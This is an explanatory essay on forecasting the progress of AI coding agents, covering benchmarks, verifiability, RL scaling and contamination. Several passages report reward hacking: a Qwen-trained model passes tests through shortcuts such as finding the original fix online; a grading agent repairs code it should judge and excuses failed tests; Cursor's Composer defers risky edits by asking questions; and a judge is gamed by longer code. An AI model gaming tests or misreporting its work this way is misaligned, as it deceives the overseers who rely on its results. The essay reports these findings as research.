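# Will the limitations of AI coding tools be solved? How to forecast what these tools will be able to do

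## AI coding tools and what counts as solving a limitation

AI coding tools are products that use a language model to write, change, test or review software. A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it, including source code. It can complete a half-written function and usually answer questions about it. Since 2021 these tools have gone from finishing single lines to working for days on a project, and at each stage users have found things they do badly. People who try to forecast whether and when a particular shortcoming will be fixed often misunderstand each other, because "the tool can't do this" and "this is solved" can each mean several different things.

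### From finishing lines to running projects

GitHub (2021), whose site stores and shares source code, announced Copilot on 29 June 2021. Copilot looked at the code a programmer was working on and suggested "whole lines or entire functions" as the programmer typed. The programmer did everything else, including choosing the file, running the code and checking whether the suggestion was any good. Copilot ran on Codex, a model from OpenAI. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex on 164 small hand-written problems, each of which required writing one Python function from a short description. Codex solved 28.8% of them with a single try.

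Chat assistants came next, with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers could describe a problem in ordinary language and question the answer. An assistant could explain an error message or draft a whole script, but the programmer still had to copy text between the chat window and the project and report what had gone wrong.

A coding agent does that carrying itself. It works in a loop, reading files, running commands, checking the output and revising, with little or no human input. GitHub described the steps when it launched its own agent in May 2025. A programmer assigns the agent an issue, which is a written request or bug report. The agent starts a virtual machine, copies the codebase, searches it, and posts its changes to a draft pull request, a proposed change that awaits approval. It then tags the programmer for review and revises in response to comments. GitHub recommended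 the agent for "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases".

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, dates the next change to November 2025. According to ClawBeat's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), a machine-written summary of his keynote, the models released that month were only modestly better than their predecessors, yet coding agents built on them went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. This is one experienced user's judgment, not a measurement, but it fits a recurring pattern with these tools, in which a small improvement in a model can move a product past a threshold that matters to its users.

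By late 2026, the leading agents were taking on much larger jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released on 9 November, describes the model working for days on loosely defined problems across several codebases, testing its own changes and directing hundreds of subagents (further instances of a model, each doing part of the job). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) relays the company's account of one such job, in which a team of agents moved a critical production service from Python to Rust, and the service then started about 26 times faster. OpenAI released its competing models on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Both run in Codex, OpenAI's coding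 agent. Google added three Gemini 4 models in the same fortnight, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Nearly all of these descriptions come from the companies selling the models, so they are decent evidence that an agent has done a task at least once but weak evidence of how often it does so.

### Models, harnesses, tests and training

Programmers always use a model through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) calls the harness scaffolding that lets a model manage more complex tasks. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses as well as products.

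Changing the harness can greatly affect how many tasks a model completes, or make almost no difference. *RACE-Bench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents, all running on a DeepSeek model, the same 528 requests for new features from 12 open-source Python projects. The weakest agent completed 29% of the requests and the strongest 70%. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set 200 larger feature-building tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11.0% of them in Claude Code and 10.5% in OpenHands, another harness. So when someone reports that a model cannot do something, it is worth asking which harness it ran in, though a better one may not help.

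RACE-Bench and FeatureBench are benchmarks: fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In episode *47* of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR describes their usual life. Models do poorly when a benchmark is new, developers improve them, and eventually the best score nears 100%, or stops a little short because some of the tasks contain errors. At that point, which the field calls saturation, the benchmark no longer tells the best models apart. (METR's own answer to the problem is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.)

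Scoring usually depends on automated tests. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the result. For a task that adds a feature, benchmark designers use two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change, so passing them afterward shows that the feature exists. Pass-to-pass tests already pass before the change, so passing them again shows that the agent broke nothing they cover. Zhou and colleagues count a task as complete only if every test in both sets passes.

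The same tests can be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and training adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored better. If a test suite supplies the score, the model can practise at great scale with nobody marking its work. Zhou and colleagues point out this use for their method, which had already produced 3,825 environments in which a program can check the answer. A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked quickly and automatically like this. A judgment task is one whose quality only an expert or later events can assess, such as choosing a design that will be easy to change in five years. Rein says METR measures models on software partly because the results are easy to check. He acknowledges that developers have concentrated on software too, so scores there may overstate the models' abilities elsewhere.

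### Four kinds of limitation

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to let customers split one invoice between two payment cards, in a billing system that is fifteen years old and several million lines long. Adding a feature like this is harder than fixing a bug, for reasons that Liu and colleagues set out. A bug report describes a visible failure, and the agent has to restore behaviour that somebody already intended. For a new feature, the agent has to infer behaviour that does not exist yet, decide where it belongs, and leave everything else working. New features also tend to take more code. *CodeSpec* (2026) puts the average FeatureBench task at about 800 lines, against about 32 for SWE-bench, a benchmark built largely from bug reports.

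If the result is bad, the agent may lack a skill that the job requires, in which case more attempts will not help. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), an article on a study led by Alex Gu, describes a possible example. Models searching a codebase often retrieved code with a similar name when they needed code with a similar function. In the billing system, an agent might build the whole feature on a routine called "split payment" that in fact handles refunds. Gu told Brodsky, in *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, that models also had more trouble with rare programming languages and specialised libraries because they had seen few examples of either. Both accounts date from mid-2025 and describe the models of that time. In the more recent RACE-Bench results, agents usually understood what a request was for but did worse when they had to turn that purpose into concrete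 steps.

Low reliability is a different complaint, in which the agent has every skill it needs but still fails too often. Liu and colleagues divide feature work into four stages: understanding the request, finding the files, finding the right places within them, and planning the change. If an agent got each stage right 90% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would get all four right about 66% of the time. The company would see the agent build the card feature correctly one day and fail at a very similar request the next.

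Tests also miss some kinds of poor quality. An agent's code can split the invoice correctly and pass every test, but duplicate a rounding rule that already existed elsewhere or write card numbers to a log file. Compagna (2026), writing for the security vendor Endor Labs, ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex on a set of real-world coding tasks and scored the results twice, with 82.1% passing on function and 34.1% on security. The vendor sells protection against this problem, so an independent figure would be useful, but the comparison does score the same tasks both ways. Liu and colleagues warn of a subtler problem, in which a patch passes because of a coincidence in the agent's reasoning and so conceals a mistake.

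FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, is meant to measure quality more broadly. Anthropic describes it as testing whether models can solve difficult tasks while meeting the standards of a high-quality production codebase. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so part of the gap may come from task difficulty rather than quality standards.

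The last kind of limitation lies outside the tool. For example, a request may not say what should happen if a second card is declined, the only engineer who understands billing may have forty changes waiting for review, or the agent may have no access to the payment provider's test server. Some of these limitations are deliberate rules, which a more capable model does not change. GitHub restricts its agent's internet access to a list of trusted addresses, confines it to branches it created, and doesn't let the person who asked for a change approve it.

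The border is blurry. An agent that noticed the gap about declined cards and asked about it would remove part of the obstacle, and Gu counts knowing when to ask among the abilities that models lacked in 2025. Product design can also shift the border. DeepSeek's prototype "Super-agent", released on 31 October 2026, watches developers' group chats and proposes fixes that nobody requested, though somebody still has to decide whether to accept them. The Straits Times reports that this design is meant to use as little human attention as possible.

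### Four senses of "solved"

A claim that agents can now add features to large, old codebases might mean any of the following.

1. The tool can do it sometimes: among many attempts, at least one succeeds.
2. The tool does it reliably: a single attempt nearly always succeeds.
3. The tool does it in ordinary work without repair: the request is as vague as real requests are, the codebase is the company's own, and reviewers accept the result without a person having to fix it.
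4. The tool does it at an acceptable price, counting the model's fees and the time people spend on instructing and checking it.

The distance between doing something sometimes and doing it reliably was already visible in 2021. Chen and colleagues reported a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. With one attempt Codex solved 28.8% of the problems; with a hundred it solved 70.2%. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

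pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For one problem in the paper, the model's chance *p* of success on a single try was 0.005, or one in two hundred. At that rate, the model has a 39% chance of solving the problem at least once in a hundred tries.

Somebody then has to find the correct attempt. For a version of Codex with extra training, at least one of a hundred samples was correct on 77.5% of the problems, and the tests could identify it. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct on 44.5% of the problems. A tool that succeeds only sometimes can therefore be enough in practice where good tests already exist, but they seldom exist for a new feature in, for example, a fifteen-year-old billing system.

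FeatureBench shows one limitation that was solved only in the weakest sense. Claude Opus 4.5, in Claude Code, completed 11.0% of the tasks, so it could sometimes build features of that size, but not reliably. On average, it passed 43.3% of a task's fail-to-pass tests, so much of the unfinished work was partly right, but a company can't ship a feature that only half works.

Ordinary work would have been even harder. Zhou and colleagues told the agent the exact name, inputs and outputs of the code it had to produce, because without those details a valid solution can fail the tests just for having a different interface. A manager asking for split invoices doesn't supply those details. Also, no maintainer judged whether the agent's finished code was fit to keep.

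Each attempt used about 7.5 million input tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and that companies charge for). At $8 per million, the November 2026 list price on Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2, that input would cost $60, or much less if the harness reused stored text. With eleven successes in a hundred attempts, each finished feature would cost roughly $550, which many firms might accept. Reviewing the code would be a bigger burden, because if each attempt ran to the 800 lines that *CodeSpec* gives as typical, and there were no ready-made tests to identify the successes, someone would have to read around 7,000 lines for every feature worth keeping.

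A tool's price can also fall without its ability improving. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. For a buyer who found Astra good enough but too expensive, Sol solved the problem, although it made no new task possible.

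### Two forecasting errors

Forecasts can go wrong by treating a present limit as a fixed property of the technology. In July 2025, MIT stated that models "struggle profoundly with large code bases." A reader who took that as permanent would have been unprepared for a report from the payments company Stripe, included in Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, that Fable 5 had carried out in one day a migration across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team over two months. This is a customer's account in a seller's announcement, and a migration tends to repeat one kind of change many times, unlike designing a new feature. Still, it shows that a model can sometimes do one kind of work at that scale.

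The opposite mistake is to conclude that a limitation has vanished, or will vanish, because a score is rising. The best SWE-bench score rose from below 10% to over 70% within a year, but a high score there did not mean that Claude Opus 4.5 could reliably build whole features. It scored 74.4% on SWE-bench and 11.0% on FeatureBench. The 11.0% is for a model from November 2025, though, and quoting it a year later as the state of the art would mean assuming that the limitation had persisted.

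## Arguments for and against expecting progress to continue

Claude Opus 4.5 rarely finished a FeatureBench task, but many people would expect some later model to complete most of the benchmark. The reasoning behind that expectation usually has four premises:

1. Coding tools have improved steadily for years.
2. The things that go into them (computing power, money, training tasks and research effort) will keep growing.
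3. The skills that benchmarks measure are the skills that users need.
4. Nothing will break the link between those inputs and those skills.

If all four hold, the limitation will be solved, and the past rate of improvement gives a rough date. There are reasons to doubt each of them, but not all are reasons to expect slower progress. For example, if AI sped up AI research, progress would be faster than the past rate suggests.

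### Limits that have already fallen

Holden Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, argues from history that AI no longer has "stable, well-understood limitations". Until about 2015, anyone could name simple tasks that people did well and AI did badly. In 2010 the best system in a standard image-recognition contest mislabelled 28.2% of the pictures. The better of two human annotators mislabelled 5.1%, and an AI system beat that score in 2015. Researchers introduced a benchmark for transcribing phone calls in 2000, and AI passed human accuracy on it in 2017.

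Karnofsky's other example is the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", where the AI has to work out what "it" refers to. In 2016 the best entrants to a prize contest barely beat guessing. By 2019 AI systems had reached the 90% accuracy that the prize required, though perhaps by exploiting quirks in the questions. Researchers built a harder set to rule that out, and a language model passed human accuracy on it in 2022.

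These histories support the claim that limitations get overcome, but they don't show steady progress. The three limitations lasted about 5, 17 and 11 years from the start of their benchmarks. Someone extrapolating from the Winograd results in 2016 would have predicted almost no improvement, but scores reached 90% three years later.

Karnofsky concludes that for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that AI will soon do it too. This is partly a claim about what we don't know. If nobody can name a lasting barrier to AI building features in an old codebase, a forecaster shouldn't assume there is one, but also can't infer when AI will be able to do it. Karnofsky was writing for policymakers, who may need to prepare for something that only might happen, but a company deciding how many code reviewers to hire next year needs an estimate of the probability.

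He also concedes that some systems may have reached human-level scores through heavy specialisation or because the benchmarks were flawed. But he argues that flawed measurement is unlikely to explain the whole change, because practical uses of AI grew quickly over the same period.

### Limits that nobody measures

Karnofsky's three examples all came with fixed questions and known answers. Limitations this well defined become benchmarks, and people remember when AI overcomes them. An engineer who complains that an agent's code "isn't how we do things here" may be describing an equally real limitation, but nobody can measure progress on it. Because vague limitations like this never enter the record, nobody can say how many have been overcome. The record therefore probably overstates how often AI overcomes its limitations, and it's hard to know by how much.

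The AI researcher Jason Wei comes close to conceding this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have had answers that a machine can check quickly and in bulk, and that benchmarks without this property would struggle to become popular. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the usual recipe for benchmarks as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. It calls this recipe obsolete because models now do so well on such tasks, but considers work that is hard to grade "far from saturated".

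Benchmark designers also select questions in a way that exaggerates progress. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, leaves out any question that an AI model could answer during development, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*. The first scores were therefore bound to be low. A new model with the same overall knowledge but different gaps would have scored higher than the models used as the filter, which would have looked like progress. Some of the later rise in scores was surely real progress, but it is hard to tell how much from the scores alone.

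With more effort, researchers can turn some vague complaints into measurements. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) introduces *CodeThread*, a method in which coding agents make a second change on top of a first one written by either a person or an agent. The agents more often did worse when building on an agent's code, with gaps in success rate of up to 13.1%. This measures part of what engineers mean by code that is hard to change, although most codebases go through far more than two changes. Epoch AI suggests using judgments that people already make about each other's work, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Math Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

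The selection problem would matter less if unmeasured skills tended to improve along with measured ones. People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this isn't true of current AI, which can do very well on one problem and surprisingly fail on a similar one. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

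Some of the information a tool needs is also missing from its training data. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the view that AI will change most work slowly, notes that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. A billing team may know that one large customer's invoices always need an exception, and no public benchmark will test for that. An agent that reads the team's chats, as DeepSeek's prototype does, could pick up some of this knowledge.

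### Why testable failings should go first

Failings that tests can detect should be fixed sooner than failings of design or judgment. Reinforcement learning needs an automatic score for every attempt, and software tests provide one, so developers can train a model directly against any failing that a test detects. Other failings will improve only as a side effect of progress elsewhere, or through slower methods such as imitating good examples.

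Wei calls the general principle verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make training easier:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a machine can check many solutions at once;
- the check closely tracks real quality;
- the check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

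He adds that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance. Checking an unfamiliar program by reading it is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, anyone can check any number of attempts. Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that an AI can practise a task if it can start again from scratch, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Otherwise, he says, developers have to hope that the skill emerges through generalisation, or use weaker methods.

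In the example of splitting an invoice between two cards, a test can check in a moment whether the two payments add up to the total. The question of whether the design will be easy to change in five years meets almost none of the criteria on Wei's list. For example, engineers disagree about the answer, and confirming it takes five years.

Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that AI has already solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But if nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, there are few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The training mechanism is a better reason to believe the prediction.

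The verifiability argument can also be checked. In Compagna's test, GPT-6 Astra's code did far worse on security than on function. This isn't necessarily a failure of judgment, because many security flaws are testable: an attack on the finished program either works or doesn't. If the argument is right, the gap should shrink quickly once developers train models against realistic attacks. If it stayed wide after such training, that would be evidence against the argument.

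Tests are an imperfect score, however. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that about a quarter of the patches that pass the tests in a training collection are wrong. Counting how many tests a patch passes can also mislead. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeLift* that one hard test may cover one function and a hundred trivial tests another, so a patch can pass most of the tests and still miss the part that matters.

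During training, a model can also learn to pass tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the developers of the Qwen models trained a model to fix bugs, once with tests alone and once with tests plus a monitor that penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the model trained with tests alone passed without shortcuts in 40.22% of attempts and with them in another 28.57%. The model trained with the monitor passed without shortcuts in 60.53% of attempts and with them in 0.56%. During training without the monitor, the overall pass rate could stay high while the rate of passing without shortcuts fell.

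*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), however, argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both findings could be right. Random errors in the reward may largely average out over many attempts, while errors that the model can learn to trigger become more frequent with training. If so, the noise in today's tests would not greatly hinder progress, but developers would have to keep closing the loopholes that stronger models find. The Qwen team agrees about the loopholes and argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

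### Training on work that is hard to check

If developers could easily score design and judgment, they could work on those failings sooner. Several groups tried to score them in 2026. In the simplest approach, a second model marks the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no automatic check. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a related method in which a judge model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer.

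The Qwen team tried using rubrics to grade web pages, which can look terrible even when their code runs without errors. When the judge looked at the source code and screenshots, the model learned to write ever longer code, because length raised its score. The team then built a judge that operates each page in a real browser and grades what happens. Using this judge to select training examples raised an intermediate model's score from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark with human evaluation.

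The team used an agent to grade whole projects written from scratch. To check the agent, the team asked it to choose the best of up to four versions of a project and compared its choice with the results of the project's real tests. Agreement was 57.9% with the first improved set of instructions and 67.4% after three more revisions, but adding still more rules lowered it to 59.6%. Along the way, the agent sometimes repaired the code it was supposed to grade or made excuses for failed tests. A score this noisy can help filter training examples, but it is much less reliable than a good test suite.

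Users are another source of judgment. The Qwen team collected 125,528 records of its company's engineers working with a coding assistant, and labelled each reply by whether the engineer seemed satisfied. Compared with ordinary training on the same conversations, training on these labels raised the model's score from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal software benchmark and from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench scores patches with tests, though, so the gain there doesn't show that the model's designs got better.

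Cursor, which sells a code editor, trains its Composer model on its customers' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, but they come from ordinary work, which benchmarks usually miss. The model found loopholes here too. At one stage it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

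The most ambitious attempt, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested research judgment by training models to read two paper abstracts from the same field and period and predict which paper would get more citations. Training raised one model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, which came after its training data, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Citations are only a proxy for good judgment, since they partly reward fashionable topics. The study still suggests a way around slow feedback, because citations take years to build up but older papers already have them. The histories of software projects hold a comparable record of which designs later programmers kept and which they had to remove. None of these studies trained a model on that record, but its existence makes it risky for a long-range forecast to assume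 that judgment can't be scored.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Most of it traditionally went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning came afterwards and at first used very little compute by comparison. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this made the early gains from reinforcement learning seem to need less compute than later ones would.

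Ord compared how much a model's score rises with more compute for reinforcement learning and with more compute for inference, which lets the finished model think longer about each problem. In OpenAI's published charts, raising the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much inference compute. He estimates that the same gain would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. His evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from one company's charts, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis. A rougher comparison between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench fits the pattern.

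The poor exchange rate mattered little while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of the bill. If pre-training costs 1 unit, successive tenfold increases change the total as follows:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row brings about the same improvement, but the compute needed for the next row rises steeply once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far behind, and that they could perhaps scale up reinforcement learning tenfold once more before total compute rose steeply.

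If this cheap growth explains why tools improved so fast in 2024 and 2025, progress should slow towards its earlier pace once the growth ends, though it needn't stop. The improvement in models since Ord wrote doesn't refute him, because he allowed for another jump and companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for each stage.

Progress may also reach a limit that extra compute can't raise. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that scores in a training run approach a maximum, and that researchers can predict the later part of the curve from the early part. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that scores usually level off only very late, and that predictions are less reliable for coding than for mathematics. An outsider could easily see steady gains until shortly before they ended.

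Ord's calculation holds the training method fixed, but a better method can get more from the same compute. For example, the Qwen team's monitor improved the score that the model learned from, which raised honest success by about 20 percentage points. A method that needed a tenth of the compute for the same result would replace one of Ord's tenfold increases in compute.

Training tasks could run short as well. Developers can automatically turn records of past bug fixes into many exercises, but few are both hard and sound. The Qwen team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the request. AI could help by writing better tests, but only if it writes them well. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent that fixed 61.2% of bugs without extra tests fixed 57.3% when a weak model wrote tests for it and 65.3% when GPT-5.6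 Sol did. After the researchers trained separate models to write tests and to make repairs, the pair fixed 72.6%.

The largest possible offset is AI that does AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself, with each generation helping to build a better one, and that this will overturn current arguments about what AI can't do. Anthropic and OpenAI already report that AI is speeding up their own research somewhat. Much of that research can be tested by checking whether a new training method raises a model's score, so the verifiability argument is a reason to expect AI to get good at it.

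Choosing which experiments deserve scarce compute is a judgment task, however, and faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. Training agents for long research tasks is also difficult. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training tends to stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to verify. AI help is a good reason not to treat Ord's costs as a firm limit, but forecasting that it will cancel them exactly would require much better evidence.

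### The self-driving precedent

Self-driving cars are a well-known case of a technology that worked early but took far longer than expected to become dependable. They showed promising results in 2007, in a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held on mock city streets. By 2023, according to *The AI Progress Paradox*, cars from Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles without a driver, but self-driving cars were still not ready for general use. The essay attributes the delay to the variety of things that happen on roads, such as police directing traffic, fire hoses lying across the street and a ball rolling in front of the car.

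Rare situations are slow to learn from. If one comes up once in a million miles, a fleet of self-driving cars has to drive about ten million miles to encounter it ten times. Going from 99% success to 99.9% means removing nine out of every ten remaining failures, and those are usually the rare ones. Prospect reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of self-driving cars to argue that AI will take decades to transform most fields.

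Software has an advantage over self-driving cars because programmers can create many rare situations on demand. A test can simulate a customer's second card being declined, and can do so thousands of times in an afternoon. Jackson and colleagues say reinforcement learning works so well for code, compared with robotics, partly because realistic practice environments are easy to build. Mistakes also tend to do less harm. A faulty patch can sit in a pull request until someone rejects it, and a team can often roll back a bad release within minutes. A coding agent that fails one time in five can still save a company work if tests and reviewers catch the failures, whereas nobody would ride in a car that crashed once in every thousand trips. So coding tools can become useful, and earn money for further development, long before they can handle the rare cases.

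The comparison holds better where a mistake does damage before anyone notices, or can't be undone. A team can restore yesterday's code, but it can't recall leaked card numbers, and it may not be able to recover customer records that an agent deleted along with the backups. Programmers can also write tests only for situations they have thought of, and people are harder to simulate than computers, as Jackson and colleagues found with Composer's users. Much of software's advantage depends on somebody checking the work before a mistake can do harm. A company that lets an agent release changes to its billing system without review loses much of that advantage, and should expect the last, rare failures to take much longer to remove than the common ones did.

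## What coding benchmarks have recorded

Most forecasts about coding tools start from benchmark results, either pass rates (the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes) or METR's time horizons. Pass rates are easier to understand, but each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, and models tend to reach near-maximum scores within a couple of years. Time horizons cover a much wider range but depend on more assumptions, including how long each task would take a person.

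### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench is the best-known record of pass rates on realistic code. Researchers led by Carlos Jimenez and John Yang released it in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. They built each task from a problem that a project's programmers had already fixed:

1. They found a pull request that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests.
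2. They took a copy of the project as it stood just before that change.
3. They ran the tests with and without the programmers' fix, to learn which ones the fix turned from failing to passing.

A model receives the text of the issue and the old copy of the code, without the fix or the new tests. It returns a patch, a set of edits to the code. The model solves the task only if the patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test.

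Building a benchmark from issues that programmers have already fixed takes little work, because the projects supply the problem, the solution and the tests. But the solutions are public, so a model may have been trained on them. And the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject a different one that is just as good. For example, an issue might ask for a clearer error message, and the test might pass only if the message uses the exact words the original programmer chose.

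### From 2% to withdrawal

In the first published SWE-bench results, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that programmers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33% on the Verified one, so comparing early scores on the original set with later scores on the Verified set overstates progress.

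TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that even on the Verified set alone, the top score rose from 4.4% at the end of 2023 to about 72% a year later, when OpenAI announced o3. TIME credits much of this rise to better harnesses around the models. Progress then slowed. Eleven months after o3, in November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, a gain of nine points. Zhou and colleagues reported 74.4% for the same model, probably because the harness was different. That 6.5-point gap equals most of a year's progress at the slower pace.

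OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set on 23 February 2026 and urged its competitors to stop too. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, an essay on AI benchmarks, describes the audit behind the decision. OpenAI examined 138 of the set's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found material problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The audit didn't establish how many of the other 362 tasks were sound.

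The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their answers in training. Every leading model OpenAI tested could, for some tasks, reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a problem and its answer when given only the task's ID. OpenAI concluded that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities".

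OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Notes from the Circus reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July because roughly 30% of the newer tasks were also broken. In the eight months before the withdrawal, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

### What faults do to a trend line

Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks, 16 of which have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. An older model can solve 60% of the other 84 tasks and a newer one can solve 80%, so the true gain is 20 points. Their scores on the full benchmark would be about 50% and 67%, a gain of only 17 points. No model could score above 84%, however good it was. A forecaster who didn't know about the faulty tests might see scores level off near 84% and conclude that the technology had reached a limit.

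Now suppose the newer model was trained on the original fixes and can reproduce them for half of the faulty tasks. Its score rises to 75%, and the gain appears to be 25 points. Contamination exaggerates progress if newer models have had more exposure to the answers than older ones. This is likely, because the fixes and discussions of them spread online over time. If contamination had raised every model's score equally, the scores would all be too high but the trend would be about right.

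Tests can also be too lax and accept patches that don't work, which raises scores. The effect on the trend depends on whether newer models produce more or fewer such patches. Project maintainers' reviews of passing patches are a more direct check on this than the scores.

Broken tasks alone can't explain the rise in SWE-bench Pro scores from 23.3% to 80.3%, even if they make up 30% of the set. At worst, the model that scored 80.3% passed every broken task, and its other 50.3 points came from passing 72% of the sound ones. At best, the model that scored 23.3% passed no broken tasks and 33% of the sound ones. The success rate on sound tasks therefore rose from at most 33% to at least 72%. Contamination could still explain some of this rise, though the benchmark uses public code with licences that discourage companies from training on it, in an attempt to limit the problem.

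Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 11.0% on FeatureBench, which left much more room for improvement. But neither score is from the models released in November 2026, and both benchmarks are too new to have a history like SWE-bench's. Forecasters therefore have long records only for benchmarks that no longer distinguish the best models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

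*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated the first time horizons using 170 tasks that ranged from about a second of human work to around 30 hours. The easiest were single decisions, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation took people about 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats took 56 minutes. One of the harder tasks, at 8 hours, was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing special code for graphics processors.

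To time the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. Where reliable human times don't exist, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

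METR then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds of success by β.

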